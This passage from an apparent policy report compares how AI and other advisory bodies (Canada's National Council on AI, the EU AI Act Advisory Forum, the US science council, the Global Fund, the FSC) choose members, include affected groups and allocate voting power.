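| Ajay Agrawal | University of Toronto | Research | Co-founded an investment firm |
| Yoshua Bengio | Université de Montréal | Research | None |
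| Sanja Fidler | University of Toronto | Research | Formerly led a laboratory at Nvidia |
| Gillian Hadfield | Johns Hopkins University | Research | None |
| Valérie Pisano | Mila, an AI research institute | Research | None |
| John Graham | CPP Investments | Business and finance | Invests public pension money |
| Jordan Jacobs | Radical Ventures | Business and finance | None |
| Eric Lamarre | McKinsey | Business and finance | None |
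| Louis Vachon | National Bank of Canada (former head) | Business and finance | No longer runs the bank |
| Michelle Zatlyn | Cloudflare | Business and finance | None |
| Patrick Pichette (ex officio) | Digital Transformation Canada | Public office | Was a venture capital partner until recently |
| Thomas Pitfield | Senate of Canada | Public office | Founded a political data company |
| Jody Thomas | National security adviser (former) | Public office | No longer holds the post |

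By this rule the council has five researchers, five people from business and finance, and three from public office. The group is so small that a few doubtful cases could lead people to disagree honestly about whether business has a majority. Moving Agrawal, Fidler and Pichette to business would raise its total to eight of 13, while moving Graham to public office would reduce it to four.

By any reasonable count, the National Council has no member from a union, a consumer group or an Indigenous organisation. This is the main complaint in AI by All's open letter, *Canada's National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*. Critics had called the 2025 task force skewed, but it included a union researcher and the head of the First Nations Technology Council, so its more permanent successor has a narrower membership. Labour and culture each have their own advisory council, and the culture council's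 members will rotate to bring in a wider range of expertise, according to BetaKit. But those councils are further from the Prime Minister, who will personally help set the National Council's agenda.

Safety is better represented than affected groups are. Two of the council's 13 members work mainly on the dangers or control of advanced AI, though the council's remit is much wider. Bengio is one of the best-known scientists to warn of catastrophic risks from AI, and Hadfield works on governance and AI alignment (making systems pursue the goals people intend). Bengio also chairs the government's safety group and belongs to the 2019 council, according to ISED's *Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group*. This should help the three bodies share what they know, but ministers who consult all of them will hear his opinion of the risks three times and might mistake this for agreement among three groups of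 experts.

Carney's office promised "independent" advice. Pitfield was Carney's principal secretary before Carney appointed him to the Senate, and Carney chose Pichette to run the new digital agency only a month before the council's launch, according to Western Standard's *Carney names former adviser, Liberal strategist to AI council*. Thomas advised Carney's predecessor, Justin Trudeau. People with this experience know how to turn a recommendation into something a department can carry out, but they seem less suited to telling the Prime Minister that his strategy is failing. Pichette would also be commenting partly on his own agency's work.

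### The EU's Advisory Forum

The European Union's AI Act requires balanced membership on its Advisory Forum, which advises the European Commission and the AI Board, a group of officials from the member states. The Forum advises on carrying out the Act, which covers AI from recruitment software to the most advanced models, so safety in the narrow sense is again one subject among many.

The European Commission's *Article 67* requires the membership to be balanced between commercial and non-commercial interests and, on the commercial side, between smaller companies and other businesses. The Commission appoints the members from people and organisations with recognised expertise in AI. They serve two years, which the Commission can extend to a maximum of four. Five bodies have permanent seats: the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity, and three organisations that write technical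 standards.

The Commission ran an open call and chose 174 members from more than 700 applications. The permanent members are additional to these, according to FRA (2026), the fundamental rights agency, which brings the total to 179. Organisations can hold seats on the Forum through a named person. For example, the digital rights group Open Future (2026) announced that Zuzanna Warso would represent it. Experts on the EU's separate Scientific Panel, by contrast, sit in a personal capacity.

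Selection was slow. The call closed in September 2025, and the Commission announced the members on 1 June 2026. In April 2026, 35 organisations and researchers had asked it to speed up. They pointed out in EDRi's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026) that officials were already discussing which uses of AI to prohibit and which to treat as high-risk. Officials were also preparing the AI Omnibus, a package of changes to the Act, which according to the letter they had tested mainly in "Reality Checks" with a small group, mostly from industry. Companies with offices in Brussels could reach officials without a forum. A small charity in Lisbon that helps people challenge automated benefit decisions would have found this much harder, so the delay probably hurt such groups more.

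The membership has also drawn criticism from ECNL, a civil society group with a member on the Forum. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) reports that 36 of the 174 appointed members represent organisations registered as non-profit, and concludes that only about 21 percent of the seats go to groups that advance rights and the public interest.

That figure doesn't prove that the Commission broke Article 67. The law distinguishes commercial from non-commercial interests, and a university researcher is normally non-commercial without belonging to a registered non-profit. The Forum's 174 seats would be evenly split, at 87 each, if academics and other non-commercial members held 51 of the 138 seats outside ECNL's count, which is quite possible. Nor does registration as a non-profit show that a member represents non-commercial interests, since many industry associations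 are legally non-profit. The law also gives no numbers, so it doesn't require an even split. The Commission wanted a balance of gender, geography and expertise as well, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Each criterion is sensible, but together they make it difficult to say that any particular selection was wrong.

The rule had a clearer effect on the Forum's leadership, because Article 67 applies the same criteria to its two co-chairs. On 16 November 2026 the members elected one co-chair from the commercial side and one from the non-commercial side, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, represents non-commercial views, and an executive of Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company, represents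 commercial ones. Anyone can check whether the Forum has followed the rule, because there are only two posts and two kinds of interest to represent.

### The US President's science council

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology has much looser rules. President Trump re-established it by executive order in January 2025, with up to 24 members, whom he chooses. The order refers to bringing together people from academia, industry and government.

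In March 2026 President Trump named the first 13 members of his science council, and 12 of them were company founders, executives or investors. They included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The exception was John Martinis, a physicist who shared a Nobel prize in 2025, though he has also co-founded a company. Critics objected that a science council should have more working scientists. Under President Biden, university researchers held many of the seats, though some executives, including Su, also served.

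The White House described the new members as leading figures in science and technology, and said that more appointments would follow. It also said that the council would look at what emerging technologies mean for American workers. The members are well qualified to advise on some subjects. Huang and Su, for example, can tell the President more than almost any professor about how quickly the country can build computer chips. The council is less qualified to advise on workers' prospects, because its first 13 members included many large employers and no representative of employees.

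The choice became more important once the Super Intelligence Force asked this council to study AI risk. Brin, Huang and Zuckerberg have founded or run three of the six companies that signed the White House Accord. A council with these members could produce a well-informed study, and would have access to engineers no university could match. But if the evidence supported binding rules, some of its most prominent members would have to recommend rules for their own companies. Trump could reduce this problem by filling the remaining seats with independent researchers.

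### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

The Federal Advisory Committee Act has been the general US law for addressing lopsided advisory committees since 1972. Congress passed it partly because lawmakers feared that businesses were using official committees to get private access to government. The Act covers about a thousand committees, including the President's science council.

It requires each committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and the functions the committee performs. What counts as balanced therefore depends on the committee's job. A committee on welding in nuclear reactors can reasonably consist of welding engineers, but one on where to build the reactors should probably include people who live near the proposed sites. Agencies must also take steps to keep the appointing official and special interests from improperly influencing the advice.

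Other provisions require a committee to have a public charter, which normally expires after two years unless the government renews it. The government must announce meetings in advance and open them to the public, though it can close a session for reasons such as protecting classified information or trade secrets. The public can also read the minutes and the papers given to the committee. A federal official must approve the agenda and attend each meeting, and can end it.

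The Act has wide exemptions, which cover committees made up wholly of federal employees and those of the Central Intelligence Agency and the Federal Reserve. The Director of National Intelligence can also exempt the office's committees on grounds of national security. Under the government's regulations, a subcommittee that reports to a parent committee can usually meet in private, so it may do the detailed work there before the parent committee approves it in a short public session.

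In 2005, a federal appeals court widened the exemption for all-federal committees in a case about an energy task force led by Vice President Dick Cheney. Campaigners argued that energy executives were so involved in its work that they were effectively members. The court held that a presidential group counts as wholly federal if no outsider has a vote or a veto. So if David Sacks and Condoleezza Rice have no vote or veto on the Super Intelligence Force, it can probably hear from both without holding open meetings or balancing its membership. Advisers without a vote can still influence decisions by proposing ideas that the members adopt.

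The balance rule is hard to enforce. The Act doesn't give private citizens a right to sue, so challengers have to use a more general law on agency conduct. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether "fairly balanced" is too vague for judges to apply. Even a win can come too late to change much. In 2020 the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, challenged a commission on policing whose members all came from law enforcement. The judge agreed that this broke the Act, but by then the commission had nearly finished. He eventually let the Justice Department publish the report with a notice about the violation.

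Anyone who challenged the membership of the President's science council would face the same obstacles. Twelve business people and one physicist may not seem a fair balance for a study of AI risk, but the challenger would first need a judge willing to rule on whether the balance is fair.

### What happens when a minister removes everyone

The best recent test of removing committee members comes from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive which vaccines. Its votes have unusual influence for an advisory committee. Most private health insurers must cover a vaccine once the CDC adopts the committee's recommendation, and the committee decides which vaccines a federal programme provides free to children who might otherwise go without. The health secretary appoints its members, normally for four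 years.

On 9 June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the federal vaccine advisory committee. He said the committee had become a rubber stamp for new vaccines, accused it of conflicts of interest, and argued that only replacing every member would restore public trust. His department also said that the Biden administration had made 13 of the 17 appointments in 2024, so without the dismissals the new administration could not have appointed a majority until 2028.

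If a committee has 17 seats, four-year terms and evenly spaced departures, about four seats fall vacant each year, so a new secretary can name a majority of nine in a little over two years. When one government fills 13 seats in a single year, most of its appointees are still serving after the next presidential election. Staggered terms therefore work as intended only if governments fill vacancies as they arise. This complaint was an argument for spacing out the terms, but Kennedy could have done that without dismissing everybody.

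Two days later Kennedy named eight replacements, several of whom had publicly criticised vaccines or pandemic policy. One withdrew before the first meeting, so seven people replaced the previous 17. That month they voted against flu vaccines that contain thimerosal, a preservative that large studies have not linked to autism. Kennedy added more members in September. In December 2025 the committee voted to end the advice, in place since 1991, that all newborns should receive a hepatitis B vaccine. It voted to leave the decision to parents and doctors when the mother tests negative for the virus.

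After Kennedy gained control of the committee, many doctors and state governments stopped treating its advice as settled. The American Academy of Pediatrics published a vaccination schedule that differed from the government's, and California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue joint recommendations. An AI council could lose its standing in the same way if a minister replaced its safety researchers with people who had already promised to approve his plans.

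Nine months later, in March 2026, Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Massachusetts, ruled that the government had probably broken the Federal Advisory Committee Act when it remade the committee. The Academy and other medical groups had brought the case. Murphy suspended the appointments of 13 members and the votes the new committee had taken. The administration said it would appeal. This remedy was much stronger than the notice on the policing report, so the balance rule may have more force than its record suggested. But the ruling did not give the 17 former members their seats back.

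Most AI councils are easier to purge than the vaccine committee was. Few have a statutory basis, and almost none make decisions that insurers or hospitals must act on, so a dismissed member would struggle to find anyone with grounds to sue.

A legislature could make members harder to remove. Laws that set up British public bodies commonly allow ministers to remove a member only on grounds such as long absence, bankruptcy or unfitness. A law could also cap the number of members a minister may replace in any one year, whatever the reason. But protected members can be wrong or out of date, and voters who elect a new government may fairly expect it to take different advice. With a cap of a third each year, a minister could still replace most of a council within two years, but during that time her appointees would work alongside members she did not choose.

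## What civil society and affected groups need beyond a seat

AI affects almost everyone, so a rule that all affected people should have a say does little to help a government choose the members of an AI council. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that such a rule, taken literally, would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything, since almost any decision might end up affecting anyone.

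A more practical test for who should get a seat is whether they could lose a lot from an AI system and can't easily avoid it. Someone whose disability payments depend on a program's score can't get them from another government, so they have a stronger claim to a seat than a shopper who dislikes a store's chatbot and can go to another store.

This test doesn't help much with the most extreme safety risks. If an AI model helped someone start an epidemic, nearly everybody would be in danger, so there would be no particular group to invite. Researchers and safety organisations usually speak about these risks instead. A council can therefore include many affected groups and still have nobody who understands this part of the strategy.

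Once a government has chosen a group, someone has to speak for it. Who that should be is clearest for unions, because their members elect officers and can vote them out. Some charities have members who elect the board, while others consist of a few professionals and a donor. People rejected for jobs by software usually have no organisation, and many never learn that software rejected them.

For a group like this, officials could advertise the seat and invite organisations to register as electors if they advise job applicants. The electors would choose a member and a deputy for two years, and could replace either of them early without asking the minister. Without that power, a representative who grew too friendly with officials would have little reason to listen to anyone else.

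### The case for these seats, and the objections

Australia's Robodebt scheme is an example of what affected people can know. From 2015, the government used an automated system to find supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The system often took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then lost his job and claimed benefits. The system would calculate his income as A$500 for every fortnight, including those when he earned nothing, and could bill him for benefits he was entitled to.

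The student could spot this mistake from his own payslips. Welfare groups were calling for a halt by early 2017, but the government kept using averages until November 2019. A royal commission later condemned the scheme. Robodebt used simple arithmetic rather than advanced AI, but claimants could catch a more complicated system's errors in the same way. A seat on a council might not have been enough, because ministers had already heard the complaints. With a duty to respond, they would at least have had to explain in writing why averaging was fair.

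Seats can also help a government win consent, and they bring in critics who don't hope to sell it anything.

Critics of these seats point out that nobody elected most civil society leaders. Nobody elected the investors or professors either, but an investor on a council doesn't usually claim to speak for millions of people. A campaigner who makes that claim should be able to show who chose her. Extra members also take up time, and consulting their groups takes more, which is a reason to add a few well-chosen seats rather than one for every organisation that asks.

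Ordinary people can learn enough technical material to challenge experts, which weakens the objection that they lack the knowledge to take part. In *Impure Science* (1996), the sociologist Steven Epstein described how American AIDS activists with no scientific training taught themselves enough about drug trials to argue with the researchers who ran them. They won seats on research committees and helped change how the trials worked. But Epstein also found that the activists who mastered the science grew apart from those who hadn't. An AI council that trains its lay members could have the same problem, since a member who learns to talk like an engineer may become harder for her own group to follow.

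### Canada's open letters

AI by All addressed its October 2026 open letter to Prime Minister Carney, two of his ministers and the members of the National Council on AI. The campaign welcomes the members' experience, including their expertise in AI safety, but argues that they lack other knowledge the council needs, such as how technology affects young people's mental health and how inequality becomes built into institutions.

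Its first demand is that Indigenous peoples take part on a "Nation-to-Nation basis", through a process designed with First Nations, Inuit and Métis governments and organisations, and that the council also include people from civil society, labour, disability communities, youth, independent media and several other groups.

Indigenous peoples need a separate process partly for legal reasons. Canada's constitution recognises Aboriginal and treaty rights, and a 2021 statute commits the federal government to aligning its laws with the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. Under the declaration, states should consult Indigenous peoples to obtain their consent before adopting laws or measures that may affect them. First Nations also have their own governments, and giving them an ordinary seat would treat them as one more interest group.

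Canada has more than 600 First Nations, so a single Indigenous council member couldn't commit them all to anything. Separate talks would let individual nations negotiate over a data centre on their land or the use of their health records. These talks would take longer than a council meeting, and the government would still need a way to bring the results into its national strategy.

The second part of the demand would be easier to meet, though it would still have a drawback. AI by All lists nine kinds of group besides Indigenous peoples. Giving each a seat would increase the council from 13 members to 22 and leave each member about eight minutes to speak in a three-hour meeting. But the categories overlap. A disabled trade unionist who works for a human rights organisation could fit at least three, so perhaps four new seats would cover most of the missing knowledge.

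Many Canadian groups had already fallen out with the government over its 30-day consultation "sprint" in October 2025. Three of the 26 questions in the sprint's public questionnaire dealt with safety and public trust, according to CityNews' *Critics, pollsters warn Canadians are wary of AI* (2026). More than 160 organisations and individuals signed a letter of protest. They wanted the deadline moved to 2 February 2026 and a more representative task force, according to the Centre for Free Expression's *CFE joins call for Carney government to implement better consultation* (2025). They refused to "participate in and validate" a process whose outcome they believed the government had already decided, according to the text published by BCCLA, a civil liberties group in British Columbia.

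Critics then launched their own "People's Consultation", which took submissions from 21 January to 15 March 2026. ICLMG's *Civil Society Launches People’s Consultation on AI* criticized the government for using AI rather than officials to assess the responses to its survey. The government received more than 11,000 submissions, so some use of software is understandable, but people who wrote in because they distrust AI had reason to object.

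A boycott works best when a government needs the boycotters' approval, and Canada's government published its strategy without that approval. Another coalition instead asked for a Civil Society and Communities Council alongside the task force, according to Future of Good's *Canada’s AI Task Force needs a Civil Society and Communities council*. The council's supporters also wanted the government to keep a public log of whom it had consulted, what evidence it had used and which disagreements remained. The log would cost little and would let groups show that they had made an argument even if the government rejected it.

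### Do separate councils include people or sideline them?

Canada's government can fairly reply that workers and artists have AI councils of their own. CUPE, the public employees' union, says the labour council includes representatives of 12 unions, as well as AI minister Evan Solomon, the secretary of state for labour and a senator. At the first meeting, CUPE called for strong legal protections for workers. It wants the government to ban emotion recognition at work and automated decisions to discipline or dismiss people, and to make employers consult unions before they introduce AI. A lone union member on the National Council would have had much less time to make this case.

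The separate labour and culture councils came too late to help write the national strategy, though they can influence how the government carries it out. Before the strategy came out, Solomon said it would take account of workers' views through the labour council, according to BetaKit's *Canada to create AI and Labour Advisory Council, Solomon says*. That council first met in October 2026, four months after the government published the strategy, although Solomon had met more than a dozen unions by then. The government promised the culture council on 17 March, in Canadian Heritage's *Leaders, creators and innovators come together at Canada's first-ever national summit* (2026), and named its members on 19 November, according to Canadian Heritage's *Ministers Miller and Solomon announce members of the Advisory Council* (2026).

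The labour council also has no employers among the members CUPE lists, so it can't test a compromise between unions and employers. Canada's Tripartite Advisory Council, which covers general labour policy, is a model for this. It brings together three union leaders and three heads of employers' groups, according to Employment and Social Development Canada's *Government of Canada creates new Tripartite Advisory Council for Labour Policy* (2026).

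Carney's office said he would direct the National Council's attention to areas where departments' mandates overlap, Karadeglija reported. Job losses from AI are one such area, since they involve industry policy, labour law and unemployment insurance. The National Council could therefore discuss them without the unions, which sit on a separate council. Canada could reduce this problem by letting the labour and culture councils each send a member to the National Council, see its papers and put items on its agenda.

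### What the Global Fund requires

Health policy has the closest precedent for giving affected people a guaranteed place on a national body. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, founded in 2002, pays for treatment and prevention in poorer countries. To get this funding, a country normally needs a Country Coordinating Mechanism, a national committee that includes officials, patients, charities and often businesses and foreign donors. The committee prepares the funding request, nominates the organisations that will manage the money and oversees their work. These responsibilities give it considerably more power than most AI councils have.

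To qualify for funding, each committee must include people living with HIV, people affected by tuberculosis or malaria, and people from groups at particular risk, such as sex workers or people who inject drugs. Groups outside government must also choose their own representatives through a documented and transparent process, so a health minister can't pick a patient who agrees with him. The Fund recommends that civil society hold at least 40 percent of the seats.

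Many of these groups also run health programmes, so a member may have to help choose who gets a grant that her own organisation wants. The Fund requires each committee to publish a conflict-of-interest policy, and members must stay out of decisions in which they have an obvious interest. The Fund also helps pay the committees' running costs and expects them to spend at least 15 percent of this money on engagement between non-government members and the people they represent.

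A 2016 audit by the Fund's inspector general found that many committees did too little to seek the views of people outside the committee, including people with the diseases. Many also had poor plans for overseeing grants. The Fund then tested a reform programme in 18 countries to give committees more help with both tasks. Good rules can get affected people onto a committee, but members still need time and money to stay in touch with people outside it.

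An AI council would also lack the pressure that makes these rules work. A health minister has to put up with a sex workers' representative he dislikes, because his country could lose its funding if he removed her seat. No foreign donor has that kind of leverage over AI policy in Canada or Britain. The nearest substitute would be a statute that reserves the seats and lets the groups fill them.

### Lessons from oil and mining

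The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) has similar rules for a different problem. Member countries agree to publish what oil, gas and mining companies pay the government, so that citizens can see where the money goes. Each country sets up a national group of officials, companies and civil society to run the work. Each side has the right to appoint its own members, and the civil society members must be independent of both the government and the companies.

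EITI also requires governments to let civil society members speak freely about the industry outside meetings, without fear of reprisals. Azerbaijan, one of the first countries to join, had put heavy legal and financial pressure on independent organisations. EITI's international board downgraded the country's status in 2015 and suspended it in March 2017, after which the government left.

A threat to expel a government protects activists only if the government wants to stay. In Azerbaijan's case, the board showed that it took the rule seriously, and other governments could see the consequences of breaking it. But Azerbaijan's activists lost one of the few official forums where they could question the state about oil money.

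National groups can have problems even in freer countries. *Protecting the Cornerstone* (2015), by the American research organisation MSI Integrity, reported that many of them fell short of EITI's own standards for how they should run themselves.

### Evidence that participation can fail

*Not Fit-for-Purpose* (MSI Integrity, 2020) drew on about a decade of research into 40 international multi-stakeholder initiatives, voluntary schemes that set standards for companies on matters such as forestry, palm oil and working conditions. It compared the schemes' rules for membership, monitoring and complaints, and reviewed evidence of their effects. Only 13 percent of the schemes included affected people in their governing bodies.

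The researchers concluded that the schemes had not protected people from abuses by companies and should not replace regulation. Companies had kept too much influence, and civil society groups had spent years in negotiations that produced weak standards. The researchers still thought such schemes could be useful for learning and building trust.

Supporters of voluntary schemes generally reply that the schemes were never meant to replace law and that they operate where governments enforce little of it. This reply has some force, because finding out whether workers on a palm oil plantation would have been better off without a scheme requires a similar plantation that never had one, and such comparisons are scarce. The study also covered schemes that regulate companies, whereas most AI councils advise governments. The figure on affected people is still a useful warning that organisations that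 claim to be inclusive can leave out the people they are supposed to help.

There is less research on AI bodies. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies founded in 2016, now has more than 120 partner organisations. Most are civil society groups, which pay no dues. In *Regulating Reality*, Leibowicz (2025) studied two of the Partnership's projects on synthetic media (images, video and audio that AI has generated or substantially altered). One was a competition to detect deepfakes, and the other produced voluntary guidance for companies that make or distribute synthetic media. She interviewed 13 people from organisations that had taken part and ten policymakers who had not.

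Leibowicz found that trust among the participants was critical to their work, and that technical measures such as AI labels gave audiences only limited help. But the study can't establish whether civil society had much power in the Partnership. She had worked on both projects, and only three of the 13 participants she interviewed came from civil society, compared with seven from industry. She disclosed both facts, and included the policymakers partly because they might be more critical.

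The digital rights group Access Now left the Partnership in 2020, saying it had seen no sign that the organisation had changed its corporate members' behaviour. A group that resigns has a reason to emphasise its disappointment, and one that stays has a reason to believe its meetings matter, so a public record of which proposals companies accepted would be better evidence than either group's account.

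### What makes participation work

Governments often overlook the practical conditions for taking part, such as pay. Members of Canada's Tripartite Advisory Council are not paid for their work on it, according to Employment and Social Development Canada. This is reasonable for the presidents of large unions and business associations, who already draw salaries, but a volunteer from a disability group might have to give up a day's wages for each meeting and several more days' wages to read the papers. Payment can make a member dependent on the minister, so a government should publish the rate and apply it to everyone who has no employer covering their time. EITI similarly requires national groups to be open about any allowances they pay members.

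Staff probably matter more than pay. A company's representative can ask a colleague to check a claim about model testing, while a small charity may have no one to ask. Paying four community members $10,000 a year each and giving each a half-time analyst at $50,000 would cost a government $240,000 a year, or $1.2 million over five years. That is about 2 percent of the $50 million Canada has promised its safety institute.

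Each member also needs an alternate, a named deputy who receives the same papers and can attend in her place. Large companies can send someone else, but if a charity's only AI specialist falls ill before a vote, her group is unrepresented unless a deputy is ready.

Consultation takes longer than ministers tend to expect. A union federation might need a week to explain a proposal to its branches, three weeks for them to discuss it and ten days to agree on a common answer. That is 38 days, eight more than Canada allowed for its entire sprint. Governments sometimes have to act faster, especially after a dangerous incident, but a five-year AI plan rarely requires that speed.

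The member must also be able to show her group what the body is discussing. If every paper is confidential, she has to guess what her group thinks. Details of how to get around a model's safeguards should stay secret, but a proposal about which models the government will test usually doesn't need to. Officials could write a public summary of each paper and explain what they left out.

Finally, members need protection from retaliation. A nurse who tells a council that her hospital's diagnostic software is unreliable could lose her job, and a charity that embarrasses a minister could lose its grant. Even in Leibowicz's research, several people declined an interview because of constraints from their employers. A government could bar employers from punishing members for what they tell the council and have someone other than the minister decide on members' grants. Some people would be in danger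 if they were publicly named as members. The Global Fund can waive its requirement to include members from high-risk groups in such cases, and an AI council could let migrants without legal status testify through an organisation they trust.

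## How voting and agenda rules turn seats into influence

A group's share of the seats on a council can be very different from its share of the power. Influence also depends on how many votes a proposal needs, how the other members vote, and who sets the agenda.

### Measuring voting power

The Banzhaf index measures how often a bloc's vote changes the result. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, used this approach in *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work* (1965) to criticise the county board of Nassau, New York. The board's six members had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a proposal needed 58 to pass. Any two of the three members with the most votes could pass a proposal, and no proposal could pass without two of them. The other three members, including the one with 21 votes, therefore had no power to change the result.

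The index covers every possible combination of yes and no votes. A bloc is critical in a combination if the proposal passes with its support and would fail without it. Its power is the number of times it is critical, divided by the total for all blocs.

Suppose a 13-seat AI council has six members from companies, three from universities, two from unions and two from safety organisations. Each group votes as a bloc, and seven votes carry a proposal. The companies can win with any one partner, while the other three blocs can beat the companies only by all voting together. A bloc is critical when a winning combination would fail without it. The companies are critical in six combinations, three with one partner and three with two. The universities are critical in two, when they are the companies' only partner and when they join the unions and safety organisations against the companies. Each two-seat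 bloc is also critical in two. If power is measured by a bloc's share of these twelve critical positions, the companies have half and the other blocs have a sixth each, so the universities' third seat gives them no more power than a two-seat bloc.

If one university seat goes to a company, the companies have seven votes and all of the power.

Chamber voting groups members by interest and requires a set level of support within each group. If the same four interests become equal chambers and a proposal needs the support of any three, each chamber has a quarter of the power, but fewer proposals can pass, as the last column of the table shows.

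| Blocs or chambers | Votes needed | Share of power | Combinations that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 2 and 2 seats | 7 of 13 seats | 1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 | 8 of 16 |
| 7, 2, 2 and 2 seats | 7 of 13 seats | All, 0, 0, 0 | 8 of 16 |
| Four equal chambers | Three chambers | 1/4 each | 5 of 16 |
| Four equal chambers | All four chambers | 1/4 each | 1 of 16 |

The index assumes that each bloc votes together and that every combination of votes is equally likely. Neither is quite true of a real council. If the researchers, business people and public office-holders on Canada's National Council voted as blocs, any two of the three groups could form a majority, so each would have a third of the power. But the members were not chosen to vote that way, and a researcher who founded an investment firm may vote with the business people.

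The second assumption can make the index overstate the power of a small safety bloc. On a council that advises on a general AI strategy, companies, universities and unions may all want more public money for adoption. If they agree on every budget question, the two safety members lose every one of those votes, even though the index gives them a sixth of the power.

### Three chambers for forests

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) sets the rules behind a label for wood and paper from responsibly managed forests. Its members belong to an economic, an environmental or a social chamber, each with a third of the voting power. Under FSC's (2025) rules for its latest general assembly, a vote is valid only if members holding more than half of each chamber's voting power take part. To pass, a motion needs a majority in every chamber and two thirds of the vote overall, leaving out abstentions.

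If turnout is equal across the three chambers, half of one chamber can block a motion with only a sixth of the total vote. A motion that gets 51 percent in one chamber needs an average of about 75 percent in the other two to pass.

The turnout rule gives each chamber another way to stop business. At the 2014 assembly in Seville, members voted down a motion to build international labour standards more firmly into FSC's system. Members of the social chamber walked out, and voting stopped until they came back, according to Preferred by Nature, a certification organisation that helped report on the event. Opponents of the motion said they supported the standards but not the wording, and complained that the social chamber had not negotiated with them beforehand. Others pointed out that the chamber lacked the resources to negotiate. The assembly later passed several motions on smallholders and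 Indigenous peoples.

Members of the equivalent body for palm oil, the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), instead voted 239 to 101 against requiring every category of member to be represented at an assembly, according to RSPO's *General Assembly 8-6F*. Without that requirement, a walkout is less disruptive, but the remaining members can more easily make decisions without those who left.

Environmental campaigners have accused FSC's economic chamber of abusing its veto. In Mongabay's *Is the Forest Stewardship Council going to stay fit for purpose* (2017), Grant Rosoman of Greenpeace described companies voting as a bloc to defeat motions, often without explaining why or joining the negotiations beforehand. He was on the losing side of many of those votes. He also reported that the assembly unanimously supported a motion on smallholders and kept its earlier protection for intact forests.

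The campaign group Earthsight makes a similar accusation in *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting*, but one of its main examples doesn't support it very well. In 2022 members voted overwhelmingly to move the cut-off date for converting forests to plantations from 1994 to 2020. Companies may have lobbied hard for this, but under chamber voting they could not have passed it without majorities in the environmental and social chambers.

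The dispute over large, undisturbed forests is a better test of the system. A 2014 motion led FSC to require companies to set aside 80 percent of such forest within certified areas. *FSC GA* (2025), by the timber trade body ATIBT, says that some companies would have had to protect more than half their land. The issue stalled FSC's growth for ten years, according to Utrecht University's *Motion by Utrecht biologist Joeri Zwerts on logging in primary forests*. In 2025 members agreed to replace the fixed threshold with rules based on conservation results. Zwerts, who proposed the change, belongs to the environmental chamber and had published evidence that FSC certification helps gorillas and elephants. Logging companies and environmental groups might disagree about whether those ten years were deadlock or protection.

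Some defeated ideas return within a few years. A proposal to track the volume of certified wood across the whole system did not pass in 2021–22, according to FSC's *Motions Outcome*, but a plan for a similar tracking system passed in 2025.

Chambers protect only the interests their designers had in mind. Vincent Istace of the agricultural company Olam Agri says in FSC Africa's *The core challenge* that the chambers "have become silos", and that the Congo Basin has only a fraction of the votes despite its ecological importance. In 2025 members also considered a fourth chamber for Indigenous peoples, but FSC does not list it among the successful motions. If every chamber had kept its veto, a fourth chamber would have given Indigenous members much more protection and made every later reform harder to pass.

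### Donors and implementers at the Global Fund

The Global Fund's international board, which oversees the money that Country Coordinating Mechanisms request, has ten voting members from a donor group and ten from an implementer group. The donor group has eight representatives of governments, one of business and one of private foundations. The implementer group has seven representatives of developing-country governments, two of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and one of communities living with the diseases. *The Global Fund Board*, by the DCNGO Delegation, one of the NGO delegations, explains that this design puts the largest funders and those who run the programmes on an equal footing.

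Important decisions need two thirds of each group, or seven votes out of ten, so four members of either group can block something that the other 16 members want. The NGO and community representatives hold only three seats in their group, so they can block a decision only if at least one of the group's seven governments joins them.

In 2006 this rule prevented the board from choosing an executive director. Michel Kazatchkine, a French ambassador, had the support of nearly all the donors and about half the implementers, while Michel Sidibé, a UN official from Mali, had nearly all the implementers and about half the donors. Each had more than two thirds of the whole board, but neither had two thirds of both groups, according to Rivers in *Board Plans Special Meeting After Failing to Choose an Executive Director*. After more than 20 hours of discussion, the board started a new search, and it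 appointed Kazatchkine in February 2007.

In *The Executive Director Selection*, Rivers pointed out that the rule had blocked a decision only twice in five years. He argued that a director forced through by one group would have had a weaker mandate, and he blamed the politics around the vote. Some European donors had hinted that their future funding depended on the board's choice. Donors can still threaten to withhold money when a voting rule gives poorer countries half the power in the boardroom.

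Rivers also called for fallback rules, and in 2017 the board adopted some. If the leading candidate can't win two thirds of each group, the board tries again with two thirds overall and a majority in each group. If that fails, it requires only two thirds overall, and finally only a majority of the whole board. The board kept these steps for its latest search (Global Fund, 2026). Agreeing on them in advance prevents members from choosing a tie-break that suits their candidate.

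But the fallback weakens the veto. A candidate backed by ten donors and five implementers would fail the first step but pass the second, so supporters who expect to reach 14 votes have less reason to compromise. The board chose Mark Dybul in 2026, as UA.News' *Dr. Mark Dybul to lead the Global Fund from 2027* reported. Because the ballots are confidential, outsiders can't easily tell whether he needed the fallback.

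A national AI council could reasonably use chambers to set testing priorities for a five-year strategy, where a few months' delay would do little harm. Chambers would be much less suitable for an urgent decision about a dangerous model. Vetoes also protect existing rules. In a country with few binding rules on AI, a company chamber could use its veto to block new ones, while a union or safety chamber would have few rules to protect with its own veto.

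### Consensus and hidden vetoes

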